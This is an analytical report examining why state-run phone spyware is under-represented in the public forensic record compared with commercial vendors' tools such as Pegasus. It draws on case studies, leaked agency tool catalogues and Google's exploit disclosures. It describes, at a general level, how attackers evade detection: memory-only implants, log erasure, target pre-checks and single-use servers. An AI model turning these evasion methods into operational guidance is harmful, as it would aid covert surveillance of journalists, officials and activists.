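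NoviSpy, another relevant case, has to be installed by someone holding the phone, so it is not a zero-click tool. Police had earlier taken one of the two phones while questioning its owner. The first version, which SHARE and Amnesty International helped uncover in 2024, sent stolen data to a server whose internet address belonged to the BIA, Serbia's security agency. The laboratories can therefore find a tool that matches no vendor's product, and sometimes trace it to a government. However, the BIA is hardly in the same class as the Five Eyes services, and an implant that police install by hand is much easier to find than one that arrives unseen.

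Reuters could not determine who was responsible for the Pegasus infection, and neither the Serbian government nor NSO Group answered its questions (Vicens, 2026, *More than a dozen Serbians targeted with mercenary spyware*).

The same groups had worked together in October 2023, when two members of Serbian civil society received warnings from Apple and went to SHARE, which brought in Amnesty International and Access Now. The Citizen Lab found that attackers had tried to exploit the HomeKit feature on both iPhones on or around 16 August, about a minute apart. The method resembled known Pegasus exploits, but the phones held few traces. Amnesty later attributed both attacks to Pegasus in its report *A Digital Prison*, according to Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025).

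Serbia now appears repeatedly in the public record of Pegasus attacks. One likely reason is heavy surveillance. Another is that Serbian activists know a local group that can recognise an attack and call in Citizen Lab or Amnesty within days. A country with as much spyware but no such group might not appear in that record at all.

### Germany: warnings to officials

The German members of parliament and government who received warnings from 29 October had their own official contact, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). The BSI wrote to those affected and advised them to assume their phones might be compromised. It said it had no further information about what was behind the warnings, according to *Digitalminister bestätigt Hackerangriff auf Regierungsmitglieder* (2026), a report from the German news agency dts. The government has not disclosed how many people were warned or whether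 Chancellor Friedrich Merz was one of them, IBTimes UK reports.

By 7 November nobody had published a technical analysis of the affected phones, according to Soha's *Tất cả người dùng iPhone chú ý cảnh báo khẩn từ Apple* (2026). It is too early to draw conclusions from this, because the Serbian investigators needed 20 days and only nine had passed in Germany. But if the German authorities examine the phones and never publish the results, the case will be a clear example of an attack on officials that is missing from the public forensic record, because the public will know that attackers targeted German politicians but not which tool they used.

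Even so, the public learned of the warnings within days. An attack on ministers is hard to keep secret once Apple has warned them. This explanation requires such attacks to stay secret, which is easier when a security service discovers the implant on its own.

### What security companies publish

Commercial security companies work mainly for governments and large businesses, so their reports offer a view from outside civil society. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018. Companies published 629 of them, and independent centres such as the Citizen Lab published the other 71. The researchers coded each report for details including the victims, their location and the suspected attacker, then followed three hacking operations in detail to see which parts the companies had covered.

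Only 82 of the 629 company reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society. Of these, 22 made it their main subject, 30 treated it as secondary and 30 mentioned it in passing. Only eight company reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, and two of those mentioned civil society. The independent centres, by contrast, gave priority to civil society.

The researchers attribute the difference to how the companies make money. The public reports are largely advertisements, and paying subscribers get fuller findings. Companies therefore prefer to publish on attacks with an unusual technique, a prominent victim and a notorious attacker. One company researcher said that a report needed something new, such as a zero-day.

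Coverage of APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, fits this explanation. Companies published 57 reports on the group, but only 15 mentioned its attacks on civil society and two gave them priority. Yet the security company SecureWorks found that journalists, activists and non-governmental organisations made up 36% of the targets in one of the group's 2016 phishing campaigns.

As the Citizen Lab's director, Deibert had an interest in showing that companies neglect the lab's field. But the researchers made their dataset public, and they acknowledge that their method cannot prove what caused the pattern. The data end three years before Apple began sending warnings, and since then Google, Microsoft and Recorded Future have all published on spyware vendors. A new count would probably find more than eight such reports in 629.

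The study supports the idea that the public record depends on who investigates. Company reports that covered civil society and named a state made 40 attributions, 35 of them to China, Russia or Iran. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those three countries and eleven to others, including Mexico, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia, some of which are known buyers of spyware. If companies had done most of the early phone investigations, the public might now associate phone hacking less with NSO Group and more with a few large states.

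But the same study is hard to reconcile with this explanation. A top-tier agency's zero-click attack on a minister's phone involves the unusual technique and prominent victim that companies look for. Companies had the customers, money and motive to find such attacks, yet they rarely reported one publicly.

Part of the answer may be which states the companies choose to report on. Most of the companies are based in North America, and the researchers found that they concentrate on the main adversaries of the United States. None of the 40 attributions was to a Five Eyes country or Israel. A company that sells to the US government would have little to gain from exposing a US operation. But companies did publish detailed analyses of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. And a reluctance to embarrass allies would not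 stop these companies from exposing attacks by China, which they name more often than any other state.

Security companies may also have found implants and described them only to subscribers. Outsiders cannot measure how often this happens, but it seems unlikely to account for most of the gap, because publishing the discovery of a rare phone implant would be excellent publicity for a security company.

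### How much a phone lets investigators see

Security companies can see very little on phones. On a computer, antivirus software can inspect files and running programs, so a company with millions of customers receives samples of new malware without anyone deciding to investigate. On an iPhone, a security app is confined to its own sandbox like any other app, so it cannot search the memory of iMessage or look for an implant running elsewhere in the system.

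Investigators can examine only the records they can extract from a phone, such as crash logs and other diagnostic data. Frielingsdorf (2024), in *iVerify Mobile Threat Investigation Uncovers New Pegasus Samples*, argues that this made investigations slow and expensive, and limited them to a tiny number of phones, often ones already suspected of having been hacked. Frielingsdorf co-founded iVerify, which sells phone scanning, so he has a commercial reason to stress how little others could see. But Scott-Railton and Marczak, who had nothing to sell, had described similar technical obstacles five years earlier.

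The closed design of phones explains well why companies found so few implants of any kind, but not why vendors made most of the implants that investigators did find. Apple's restrictions hide Pegasus as much as they hide an agency's implant, yet the Citizen Lab has found Pegasus many times with the same limited records. Something else must explain the skew towards vendors. It could be which phones investigators examine, the fingerprints they already hold for vendors' products, or greater care by the agencies.

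### What mass scanning has found since 2024

In May 2024 iVerify gave ordinary users a way to have their phones checked, through an app that costs a dollar. The user follows a few steps to create a diagnostic file, and the company analyses it within hours. The Record's *Pegasus spyware infections found on several private sector phones* explains that the analysis looks for the signatures of known malware and uses machine learning to find anomalies.

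The first 2,500 scans produced seven detections of Pegasus. Frielingsdorf calls one of them only a potential infection, and Help Net Security's *How widespread is mercenary spyware?* gives the total as six, possibly seven. After press coverage, 18,000 more people had their phones scanned, and iVerify found eleven new cases. Frielingsdorf (2025), in *How Democratizing Threat Hunting is Changing Mobile Security*, puts the combined rate at about 1.5 per 1,000 scans, but his totals give a lower rate.

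| Group scanned | Phones | Pegasus detections | Detections per 1,000, from these totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First users, as counted in December 2024 | 2,500 | 7 | 2.8 |
| First users, as counted in February 2025 | about 3,000 | 7 | 2.3 |
| Users who joined after the press coverage | 18,000 | 11 | 0.6 |
| Everyone up to February 2025 | about 21,000 | 18 | 0.9 |

The rate among the later users was about a quarter of that among the first ones. iVerify says its early group contained many journalists, officials and executives who were likely targets. The later users were a broader group, but people who pay for a spyware scan after reading about Pegasus are still more likely to be targets than the average phone owner, so even their rate of 0.6 per 1,000 is probably too high for the general population.

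Most of the eleven later victims worked in business fields such as finance, logistics and real estate, and one was a European government official. The infections dated from 2021 to 2023. About half of the victims had received no warning from Apple, so an investigator who waited for warnings would have missed those victims.

These results confirm half of the explanation. Civil-society laboratories had given the public a distorted picture of Pegasus's victims because executives did not bring their phones to the labs. When someone offered executives a cheap check, infections turned up. But the wider search found more victims of the same vendor, and to confirm the other half it would also have to find different attackers.

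iVerify's figures are a weak test of whether those attackers exist. The published results cover only Pegasus, although the company also tests for Graphite, Reign and Predator. It reported only cases that it could prove and whose victims it could identify. An agency's private implant matches no known signature, and at best would appear as an anomaly that needs further work. Frielingsdorf mentions several unresolved cases with possible signs of an attack. Nothing in the public figures reveals whether any of these involved an agency, or whether they were attacks at all.

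iVerify has since published more on states. It reported the crash logs of June 2025, which Apple attributes to an ordinary bug. In March 2026 iVerify (2026) described an exploit framework in criminal hands that it believes a nation-state probably built. Both reports fit the idea that wider examination brings state tools to light, but neither has produced an undisputed case of a top-tier agency hacking an official's phone.

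### What wider examination should reveal

If the choice of phones causes the skew, top-tier agencies should appear more often in the record as investigators examine more phones belonging to officials, soldiers and company staff. In the invented example above, examining 5% of these phones instead of 0.5% would cut the vendors' lead from more than four to one to about four to three. Most of the additional attacks exposed would come from agencies. But if agencies leave far fewer traces than vendors, the same effort would mostly find more Pegasus, as iVerify's first scans did.

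Recent warnings have brought new kinds of people into contact with investigators. Members of Ukraine's military received warnings in August, according to The Hacker News (2026), and German politicians received them in October. If soldiers take their phones to a group that publishes its findings, the public could learn of cases that an army laboratory would have kept secret.

Even so, phones that Apple has warned about are a poor sample for testing this explanation. Apple describes its alerts as warnings of mercenary spyware, so the phones that receive them probably contain vendors' tools more often than other hacked phones do. Investigators who found Pegasus on a minister's iPhone after such a warning would learn little about whether other ministers' phones carry an American or Chinese implant.

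A fairer test would be to check officials' and executives' phones routinely, whether or not Apple had warned the owners. The investigators would have to search for unknown implants as well as known ones, and publish their findings even when they could not name the attacker. If several years of such checks uncovered many vendors' tools and almost no others, the choice of phones would probably not be the main cause of the skew. The agencies' implants might still have been on the phones without the investigators being able to detect them.

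## The third explanation: top-tier agencies leave fewer traces and have other ways in

People who credit top-tier agencies with superior skill often treat two claims as one. The stealth claim is that these agencies hack phones but investigators can rarely detect it. The substitution claim is that they hack phones less often than one would expect, because they can get the same information in other ways. Many officials and executives may be carrying undiscovered implants if the stealth claim is right, whereas most of their phones are clean if the substitution claim is right.

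A count of exposures can't distinguish between the two claims, because the chance that every infection stays hidden, (1 − p)^n, depends on both the chance that a given infection is exposed (p) and the number of infections (n). The values in this table are illustrative.

| Phones hacked (n) | Chance that one infection leads to exposure (p) | Chance that none is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 37% |
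| 1,000 | 0.01% | about 90% |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 90% |
| 0 | any | 100% |

An agency can raise its chance of avoiding exposure from 37% to 90% by making each hack a tenth as likely to be discovered or by hacking a tenth as many phones. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about how agencies work, what tools they have and what other ways in they can use.

### How attackers reduce traces

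An implant that runs only in the phone's memory and writes nothing to storage disappears when the phone restarts, so an investigator who receives the phone a week later may find nothing. The attacker also loses access at every restart. A zero-click exploit lets the attacker infect the phone again without the target's help, but each new infection risks leaving another crash log and another record on Apple's servers.

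Attackers can also delete the logs that record crashes and running processes. They have to do this thoroughly, because a gap in one log or a mismatch between two may alert an investigator.

Attackers avoid leaving some traces by checking a phone before they infect it. They find out its model and software version, and whether it belongs to the intended target. An exploit chain written for a different version may crash the phone, and a researcher's test phone may record the whole attack.

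Short operations give investigators less time to notice anything. An attacker who copies a phone's messages and removes the implant within hours is harder to catch than one who listens for months, but misses anything the target says afterward. If the attacker uses a separate server for each target, investigators who scan for similar servers find nothing, and discovering one victim doesn't lead them to others.

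Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, combines several of these methods, though against organisations' networks rather than phones. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) describes findings on the group published in October by Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the US telecommunications company Lumen. The hackers kept some of their tools only in memory and in several cases erased or altered logs. They reached their victims through chains of hacked routers and other devices, with up to six relays between operator and victim. They used many of the early relays for a single session and then restored them to their original state. A session typically targeted one to five victims, often only one.

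The sessions averaged about four hours, and the group could build a new chain in under two minutes, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026), which cites the lead researcher's remarks to CyberScoop.

Even so, Lumen identified the network in late 2023. It has since notified hundreds of victims, and its monitoring helped uncover at least four zero-days. The researchers warn that they have not seen all of the group's activity. The case suggests that careful methods make discovery less likely but still possible, at least when a company that carries much of the traffic is looking. Discoveries can also take years to become public, as Lumen described the network publicly almost three years after finding it.

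### Vendors hide too

Charrier and colleagues at Google also believe that better operational security, meaning the precautions attackers take against discovery, has made attacks harder to observe and may have reduced the number that researchers see. They are writing about web browsers, which accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days of 2025, and they also credit browser makers with better protection.

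They say much the same about spyware vendors, whose increased attention to operational security "likely hinders discovery". Yet vendors overtook state espionage groups in Google's count for 2025, perhaps because the number of attacks with their tools has grown faster than their ability to conceal them.

Vendors can also use most of the methods described above. Their spyware often erases its own traces, and their servers may check each target first, as Candiru's did. If agencies are much harder to detect, it is probably not because they have techniques that vendors lack.

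An agency may leave fewer traces because, unlike a vendor, it doesn't have to train and support many clients. A recorded Intellexa training session, for example, became evidence against the company. An agency can keep a tool inside one organisation, use it twice a year and call off an attack if something about the phone looks wrong. This argument is plausible, but it rests on incentives. Without captured implants to compare, outsiders can't measure how many fewer traces an agency's attacks leave.

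### What leaked documents reveal about phone tools

The best evidence that top-tier agencies can hack phones comes from their own leaked documents, not from forensic examination of phones. Three sets, from the NSA, Britain's GCHQ and the CIA, cover 2008 to 2016.

In December 2013 the German magazine Der Spiegel published a catalogue of NSA hacking tools. *DROPOUTJEEP* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces the entry for an iPhone implant of that name and dates it to 2008. The implant was designed to copy files, text messages and contacts, locate the phone, and switch on its microphone and camera. It would send the data out covertly and encrypted, by text message or mobile data. The NSA listed its status as "In development". Installing the first version would require "close access methods", and the agency planned to pursue remote installation later.

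Illinois public radio station WILL's *Report Details NSA's Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data* takes "close access" to mean installation by hand, although the phrase could also cover a short-range wireless attack. The entry proves that the NSA was working on an iPhone implant only a year after the first iPhone went on sale and wanted a remote version, but not that it finished either. AppleInsider's *NSA worked on iPhone spyware to remotely monitor users, leaked documents show* says nobody outside the agency knew whether it had gone ahead with remote installation in the five years since. Apple denied knowing about the tool, according to The Next Web's *The NSA can reportedly gain backdoor access to the iPhone* (2013).

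GCHQ had got further by 2010. *Mobile Theme Briefing* (2010), a set of GCHQ slides dated 28 May and leaked by Edward Snowden, reports that the agency had adapted the core of an existing implant, WARRIOR PRIDE, to the iPhone. Its phone-specific add-ons included NOSEY SMURF, which turned on the microphone, and TRACKER SMURF, which located the phone precisely. GCHQ was confident it could retrieve any content stored on an iPhone. It only thought it could do so on Android, and it expected to finish that version in the third quarter of 2010. GCHQ's *Extracts from Mobile Device Surveillance presentations* (2014), an archive's record of the slides, identifies the Canadian signals intelligence agency, CSEC, as its partner on Android.

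Two of the add-ons are relevant to the stealth claim. PORUS hid the implant in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and PARANOID SMURF protected it. So GCHQ was building concealment into its phone implant sixteen years ago. The slides do not show how well this worked, how many phones GCHQ infected or how the implant reached them. Snowden later told the BBC programme Panorama that GCHQ could get into a phone with a text message the owner never saw, according to DW's *Snowden says UK mobile phones unsafe*. That would be a zero-click attack, but the claim rests on his word.

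The CIA's documents are the most detailed. On 7 March 2017, WikiLeaks released the first part of a collection it called Vault 7, with more than 8,000 documents that it dated to between 2013 and 2016 (The Intercept, 2017). The CIA declined to comment on them. Motherboard's *Apple Says Many of the CIA's Alleged iPhone Hacks Have Already Been Patched* reports that one table lists 14 iPhone exploits, covering software up to iOS 9.2, released in 2015. IBTimes UK's *Vault 7* reports that the CIA also held more than 20 zero-days for Android.

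The CIA got some of these exploits from others. Motherboard describes a remote exploit called Earth/Eve that the NSA bought and shared with the CIA, and that GCHQ also worked on. GCHQ found a flaw in the iPhone's kernel, and an FBI hacking unit found another in iOS 7. Other exploits came from published research. WikiLeaks, quoted in Fortune (2017), also named a contractor called Baitshop as a supplier.

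This sharing makes the contrast between agencies and vendors' clients less clear. If investigators had caught one agency using Earth/Eve, they could have made it useless to at least two others, much as exposing one client can deprive all the others of their exploit chain. But the agencies bought or exchanged individual exploits and built the rest of the system themselves. Agencies that shared an exploit therefore did not necessarily share servers, which are the easiest part for investigators to fingerprint.

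Some of the CIA's phone tools were designed to leave few traces or needed no message. MCNUGGET gave access to iPhones running iOS 8.0 to 8.1.3, but the access ended when the phone restarted. DRBOOM installed a lasting implant, but an officer had to connect the phone to a Mac by cable. The Intercept found a document in which people who appear to be CIA staff discussed how an NSA hacking toolkit had become public. The Intercept's reporter suggests that the CIA may have reused so many known methods to avoid detection, since they would not point to any particular agency.

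The files also show limits to the CIA's abilities. AppleInsider points out that an operation needs a way in, a working implant, a way to stay hidden and a way to send out data, and that the CIA had trouble combining all four on the newest Apple devices. Its exploits kept becoming obsolete as Apple updated the iPhone. Apple said its initial analysis indicated that its latest software already fixed many of the flaws.

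Vault 7 proves that the CIA had, or had access to, a varied stock of phone exploits, some of them remote. A remote exploit is not necessarily zero-click, since an attack through the web browser usually needs the target to open a page. The files also do not establish how often the agency used any of these tools. IBTimes UK's headline states that the CIA used them to spy on phones, but a list of exploits does not show that anyone was attacked with them. One document describes a unit that built implants for "high priority target cellphones", which fits a short list of targets better than mass use.

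The material in all three leaks is at least ten years old, so it is little evidence of what the agencies can do in 2026. But it shows that they had learned to hack phones, so a lack of that ability can't be why they are missing from the forensic record.

### Other ways to the same information

A top-tier agency often wants to know who a person talks to, what they say, where they go and what documents they hold. It can learn much of this without hacking the phone.

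The Chinese campaign known as Salt Typhoon collected communications through telephone companies. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers linked to China had broken into several of them. They stole customers' call records and the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics. They also copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of the House Intelligence Committee, told AP (2025) that the hackers could listen to calls live and read text messages. China denies the allegations.

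The hackers took control of routers that carry other people's traffic. NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory signed by agencies from 13 countries, says they changed the routers' settings to keep their access and in some cases to copy the traffic passing through. Chinese intelligence services could use the data to track targets' communications and movements around the world. The campaign dates back to at least 2021, and ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* reports that the group has hit organisations in more than 80 countries.

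This route leaves nothing on the targets' phones, so even a perfect examination of a senator's iPhone would not have detected it. It was also cheap, because the group didn't seem to need zero-days. By August 2025 investigators had seen it use only known flaws, so a count of zero-days would also miss these break-ins.

Salt Typhoon could collect calls, ordinary text messages and location data from telephone companies, but not the content of messages that WhatsApp or Signal encrypts from one phone to the other, because the companies can't read it. To read those messages, an agency has to get into one of the phones or find somebody who will show it the conversation. As officials move their conversations to encrypted apps, access to the telephone network becomes a worse substitute for an implant.

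Agencies can get some of the information they want from data that apps send over the internet. *Spies use smartphone apps to track people, report says* (Satter, 2014) describes Snowden documents on how the NSA and GCHQ collected such data from maps, games and social networks. The data included locations and, in some cases, political affiliation or sexual orientation. A slide published with the GCHQ briefing describes a target uploading a phone photo to a social media site as a "perfect scenario". The scale of this collection is not publicly known.

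A government can also order a company to help. The telephone companies that Salt Typhoon broke into run systems that let police and intelligence agencies with court orders monitor a person's communications, as the security association ASIS notes. The power to order companies to help especially favours the United States, because many of the companies that hold the world's messages and backups are American. A government that buys Pegasus usually has much less power over Apple or Google, so it has more reason to hack the phone.

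Legal powers have limits too. In 2016 the FBI had the phone of a mass shooter in San Bernardino, California, but could not read its contents, so it went to court to make Apple write a weakened version of the phone's operating system. The Vault 7 files suggest that an FBI unit was searching for its own iPhone exploits, so the bureau did not rely on court orders alone.

Human agents can supply documents or conversations that no implant would capture, and an agent in the right office may be able to borrow a phone for a few minutes. AP mentions a CIA effort to recruit informants in China, but there is no way to estimate from public sources how often agents make phone hacking unnecessary.

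The leaks repeatedly describe physical access to devices. Der Spiegel reported that NSA teams intercepted deliveries of electronic devices, installed spyware and sent the packages on. *Second WikiLeaks Dump of CIA Documents* (Schneier, 2017) describes tools for Macs and iPhones that the CIA could install before the customer received the device. A phone hacked this way still carries the implant, but there is no malicious message for Apple to notice, and the attack would not count as zero-click.

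Edge devices such as firewalls offer a way into an organisation's files, email and passwords. Charrier and colleagues found that just over half of the zero-days they attributed to state espionage groups in 2025 affected edge devices and security appliances. That is about seven or eight flaws. The true number is probably higher, because most edge devices can't run the monitoring software that companies install on their computers.

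The finding fits the substitution claim, with two reservations. First, most of the zero-days attributed to state groups came from groups linked to China, so we can learn little from it about how the Five Eyes or Israel work. Second, access to a network doesn't always replace access to a person. Lumen's researchers think Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt American communications and infrastructure in a crisis, and an implant on a minister's phone would not help it do that.

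These alternatives probably reduce the number of phones that top-tier agencies need to hack, but they don't replace phone hacking. The NSA and GCHQ had access to app data, legal powers and the resources of the whole alliance, yet they still developed iPhone implants. GCHQ probably wouldn't have built one that could retrieve files and switch on a microphone if intercepted traffic had met its needs.

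### What would count against the stealth claim

Investigators would find no traces on a phone whether an attack was perfectly hidden or never happened. Anyone who treats each clean phone as further proof of an agency's skill therefore makes the stealth claim impossible to refute. The claim is testable only if its supporters accept in advance that some findings would count against it.

If several captured agency implants left the same crash logs as Pegasus, ran under the same kind of false process names and reused servers, superior stealth could not explain why investigators so rarely find such implants. The Operation Triangulation implant could be compared with Pegasus in this way, but its builder is disputed and one case is not enough.

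A search with a known detection rate would also help. Investigators could infect test phones with harmless programs that imitate a memory-only implant, mix them with ordinary phones and measure what share of the infected phones a laboratory finds. If the laboratory found half of them, and then found no agency implant on 10,000 phones belonging to officials and executives, at most a handful of those phones could plausibly have carried one when examined. If it found none of the test implants, its failure to find agency implants would be very weak evidence that the phones had none.

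Apple and WhatsApp could run another test, because an implant can't erase the records they keep on their own servers. After patching an exploit, they could search those records for earlier uses of it. If searches over several years traced almost all of those uses to vendors, the stealth claim could hold only for attacks that bypass the companies' servers, for example over the mobile network or by short-range radio. Neither company publishes enough for outsiders to run this test.

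A leaked list of an agency's operations could settle more than any of these, because it would show how many phones the agency had hacked. The documents already leaked from the NSA, GCHQ and the CIA describe tools. If an agency had hacked 40,000 phones in a year without a single exposure, the stealth claim would be hard to deny, whereas it would have needed little stealth to keep 40 hacks out of the public record.

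## The fourth explanation: state operations are published without a name or under a vendor's

Investigators sometimes catch a capable state hacking phones. They may publish the flaws it used without naming it, or recognise a vendor's spyware without learning which government was using it. In both cases the state is missing from the record for reasons other than its own stealth, and in the second the attack is also counted among the vendors' cases.

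Suppose investigators publish 20 attacks by vendors' clients and 20 by top-tier agencies. They name the vendor in 18 of the clients' attacks but the agency in only 4 of the agencies' attacks. Readers would then see 18 attacks linked to vendors, 4 linked to agencies and 18 with no name attached, even though investigators caught both groups equally often.

There is good evidence that capable states go unnamed in this way, but too few of the known zero-click phone attacks are unattributed for this to explain the skew alone.

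### The operation that Google stopped

Google Project Zero (2021), Google's team that looks for unknown software flaws (zero-days), described a watering-hole attack it had discovered in early 2020. The attackers ran one server for Windows computers and another for Android phones. They used four zero-days, one in Chrome and three in Windows. Sometimes they collected dozens of details about a visitor's device before deciding whether to continue. Google called the attackers "highly sophisticated" and believed that teams of experts had written the code.

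The same attackers returned in October 2020. Stone (2021), a member of the team, reported that they used seven more zero-days against iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers through a couple of dozen websites. After Google patched one of these in Chrome, the attackers replaced it with another zero-day. They again used two servers, which went down at different times and ran different code around a shared exploit. Stone inferred from this that two operators were working together.

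That brought the total to at least 11 zero-days in less than a year. For comparison, Google firmly attributed 12 to all state espionage groups combined in its count for 2025.

Neither post named the attackers or their targets. The Record said at the time that the attackers could be a state-sponsored group or a private company that hacks for hire. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s top security teams unilaterally shut down a counterterrorism operation* (2021) then reported that they were Western government operatives conducting a counterterrorism operation, which Google stopped.

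Google had also left out the websites involved and important details of the malware, a deliberate choice according to MIT Technology Review. Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks and names government-backed hackers, had worked on the case too. The teams knew who the attackers and their targets were.

The public identification depends on this one article. *Google shutting down an active counterterrorism operation (2020)*, a short entry by Blechová in an online guide to international cyber law, relies on it for the attackers' identity. The Pixel Envy blog post *When Google Burned a U.S.-Allied Counterterrorism Operation* describes the government as a US ally and says that, as far as its author knows, neither the ally nor the targets have been revealed.

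These attacks required the targets to visit a web page, so they were not zero-click. But the case still counts against the strongest form of the stealth claim, because one team at Google caught the same Western operation twice in a year. Without the article, the public would still not know that a government was behind the operation.

### The argument inside Google

Some Google employees argued that counterterrorism operations should not be publicly disclosed. Disclosure was likely to do serious damage. A former senior US intelligence official told MIT Technology Review that some American allies can't quickly rebuild an operation after losing their exploits, and that losing them suddenly is especially worrying in counterterrorism. The official also saw an ethical difference between hacking under democratic oversight and hacking by an authoritarian regime.

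Other employees believed that Google was entirely within its rights and that disclosure protected users. The company concluded that the flaws mattered more than who the attacker was, because someone else would eventually exploit them. Everyone using the affected software was exposed until its makers fixed it.

The appeal to democratic oversight is weaker if the government was a U.S. ally. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, told the magazine that many Western democracies supervise their security agencies much less than the United States does. Also, oversight of one government can't stop another from finding the same flaw.

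The former official's objection would have applied even if Google had fixed the flaws without publishing a detailed analysis, because the patches would still have disabled the exploits. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether to stop the operation. Leaving out the attacker's name could not keep the exploits working, but it protected the government from embarrassment and may have protected the investigation of its targets.

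### Capable states that buy spyware

A state with a top-tier agency may also buy from vendors. The United States has the NSA, but its police and immigration agencies have different budgets, legal powers and targets, and the NSA is unlikely to share its best exploits with them for ordinary criminal cases.

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) is one such buyer. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) cites a New York Times report of the agency's use of Paragon's Graphite in 2022. Techdirt's *Locked Out Of NSO Group’s Pegasus Spyware, DEA Purchases Exploits* (2023) cites a Financial Times report, based on four sources, that the DEA was among Graphite's top customers.

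US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in 2024 for an unspecified product. The Biden administration soon paused it to check whether it complied with a 2023 executive order, which bars federal agencies from buying commercial spyware that threatens national security or that foreign governments are likely to misuse. The Trump administration revived the contract in August 2025.

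On 1 April 2026 ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress that he had approved the use of spyware against foreign terrorist organisations and fentanyl traffickers. NPR's *ICE acknowledges it is using powerful spyware* (2026) took this as the agency's first indication that it was using Graphite. But NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026) reports that in May the Department of Homeland Security said ICE had no relationship with Paragon or the company that had acquired it. A federal procurement website shows that the contract closed on 20 January. The department would not say whether ICE could still use Paragon's tools through a third party, so it is unclear whose spyware ICE has acknowledged using. CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware* reports that Senator Gary Peters has also asked the agency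 to explain its purchase.

NSO Group wants American customers too. In 2021 the US government put the firm on a trade blacklist that restricts American companies from selling it technology. An investor group led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds has since bought NSO, and David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, became its chairman, according to *Pegasus creator NSO Group reboots under new ownership, eyes US market* (Jacobs). *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that Friedman has promised to use his ties to the Trump administration to win business from US law enforcement. NSO spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024. In May 2026 NSO was still on the blacklist and the status of its new ownership was unclear, according to KUNR's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026). The administration had,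 however, lifted sanctions on three people linked to Predator.

European states with strong intelligence services have also bought Pegasus. Panagiotopoulos names Spain and Poland among the democracies that have used NSO's tools. Die Zeit and other media reported in September 2021 that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office had bought a version of Pegasus.

Clients and top-tier agencies are therefore overlapping groups. An agency that builds its own tools can also buy others. It might use a purchased tool on less important targets and save its own exploits for a few more important ones. A purchased tool also helps hide the agency's involvement, because investigators may name only the vendor.

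The evidence for overlap is much stronger for states than for individual agencies. The DEA, ICE and the German criminal police are law enforcement bodies, and none of the reports about them shows the NSA or GCHQ using Pegasus or Graphite. But intelligence services also buy these products. Paragon had contracts with Italy's domestic and foreign intelligence services, according to *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London* (Sandvik, 2026), which cites WIRED.

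John Fleming, executive chairman of Graphite's maker, Paragon, said that the firm sells to a select group of democracies, "principally, the United States and its allies", according to TechRadar's *Israeli spyware company confirms US government and friends are customers*. WhatsApp found about 90 Graphite targets in various countries, but investigators have confirmed only one client, Italy. If Fleming's description is accurate, some of the other clients are probably agencies of states with strong intelligence services.

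But a top-tier agency has reasons to avoid vendors for its most secret work. Paragon says that its system stops working in about 12 hours without essential updates, so a client depends on the firm's continued cooperation. The vendor may also see what the client collects. In December 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO had access to data that Pegasus gathered in Poland (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). For years the firm has said that it cannot see what its clients collect, but its executives admitted in the WhatsApp case that it controlled how data left the phone. An agency that can build its own tools would take a needless risk by letting a foreign company see its most important targets. The overlap is therefore probably greatest in police work and smallest in espionage against other governments.

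### DarkSword: one exploit chain, several attackers

Identifying a tool is less useful when vendors and intelligence services both have it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (18 March 2026) describes DarkSword, an iPhone exploit chain that several unrelated attackers had used since at least November 2025. It combined six flaws and worked on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had patched all of them by iOS 26.3. The known attacks required someone to open a malicious or compromised web page, so they were not zero-click.

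Google saw DarkSword in four countries:

| Targets in | First seen | Attacker, as Google describes it | Implant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Early November 2025 | UNC6748, with no country or company named | GHOSTKNIFE |
| Turkey | Late November 2025 | Activity associated with PARS Defense, a Turkish vendor; customer not named | GHOSTSABER, where Google could recover the implant |
| Ukraine | At least December 2025 | UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group | GHOSTBLADE |
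| Malaysia | January 2026 | A different PARS Defense customer, not named | GHOSTSABER, where Google could recover the implant |

Google uses "UNC" labels for clusters of activity that it has not assigned to an established group. It says multiple vendors used DarkSword but names only PARS Defense, and it thinks other vendors or groups may also have it.

An investigator who found only DarkSword on a phone could not tell whether the attacker was Russian intelligence or a vendor's client. Google had to distinguish the attackers by their servers, their implants and the programs that chose an exploit for each phone. The program used in Saudi Arabia sometimes chose the wrong exploit for the phone's software version. The one linked to PARS Defense chose correctly, and its operators encrypted the exploits on their way to the phone. The code used in Ukraine contained comments in Russian.

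These clues are useful but not conclusive, because anyone can write a comment in Russian and a vendor can sell the same implant to many governments. Google's case is stronger because it had tracked UNC6353 since the summer of 2025, when the group attacked Ukrainian websites with Coruna, another shared iPhone exploit kit.

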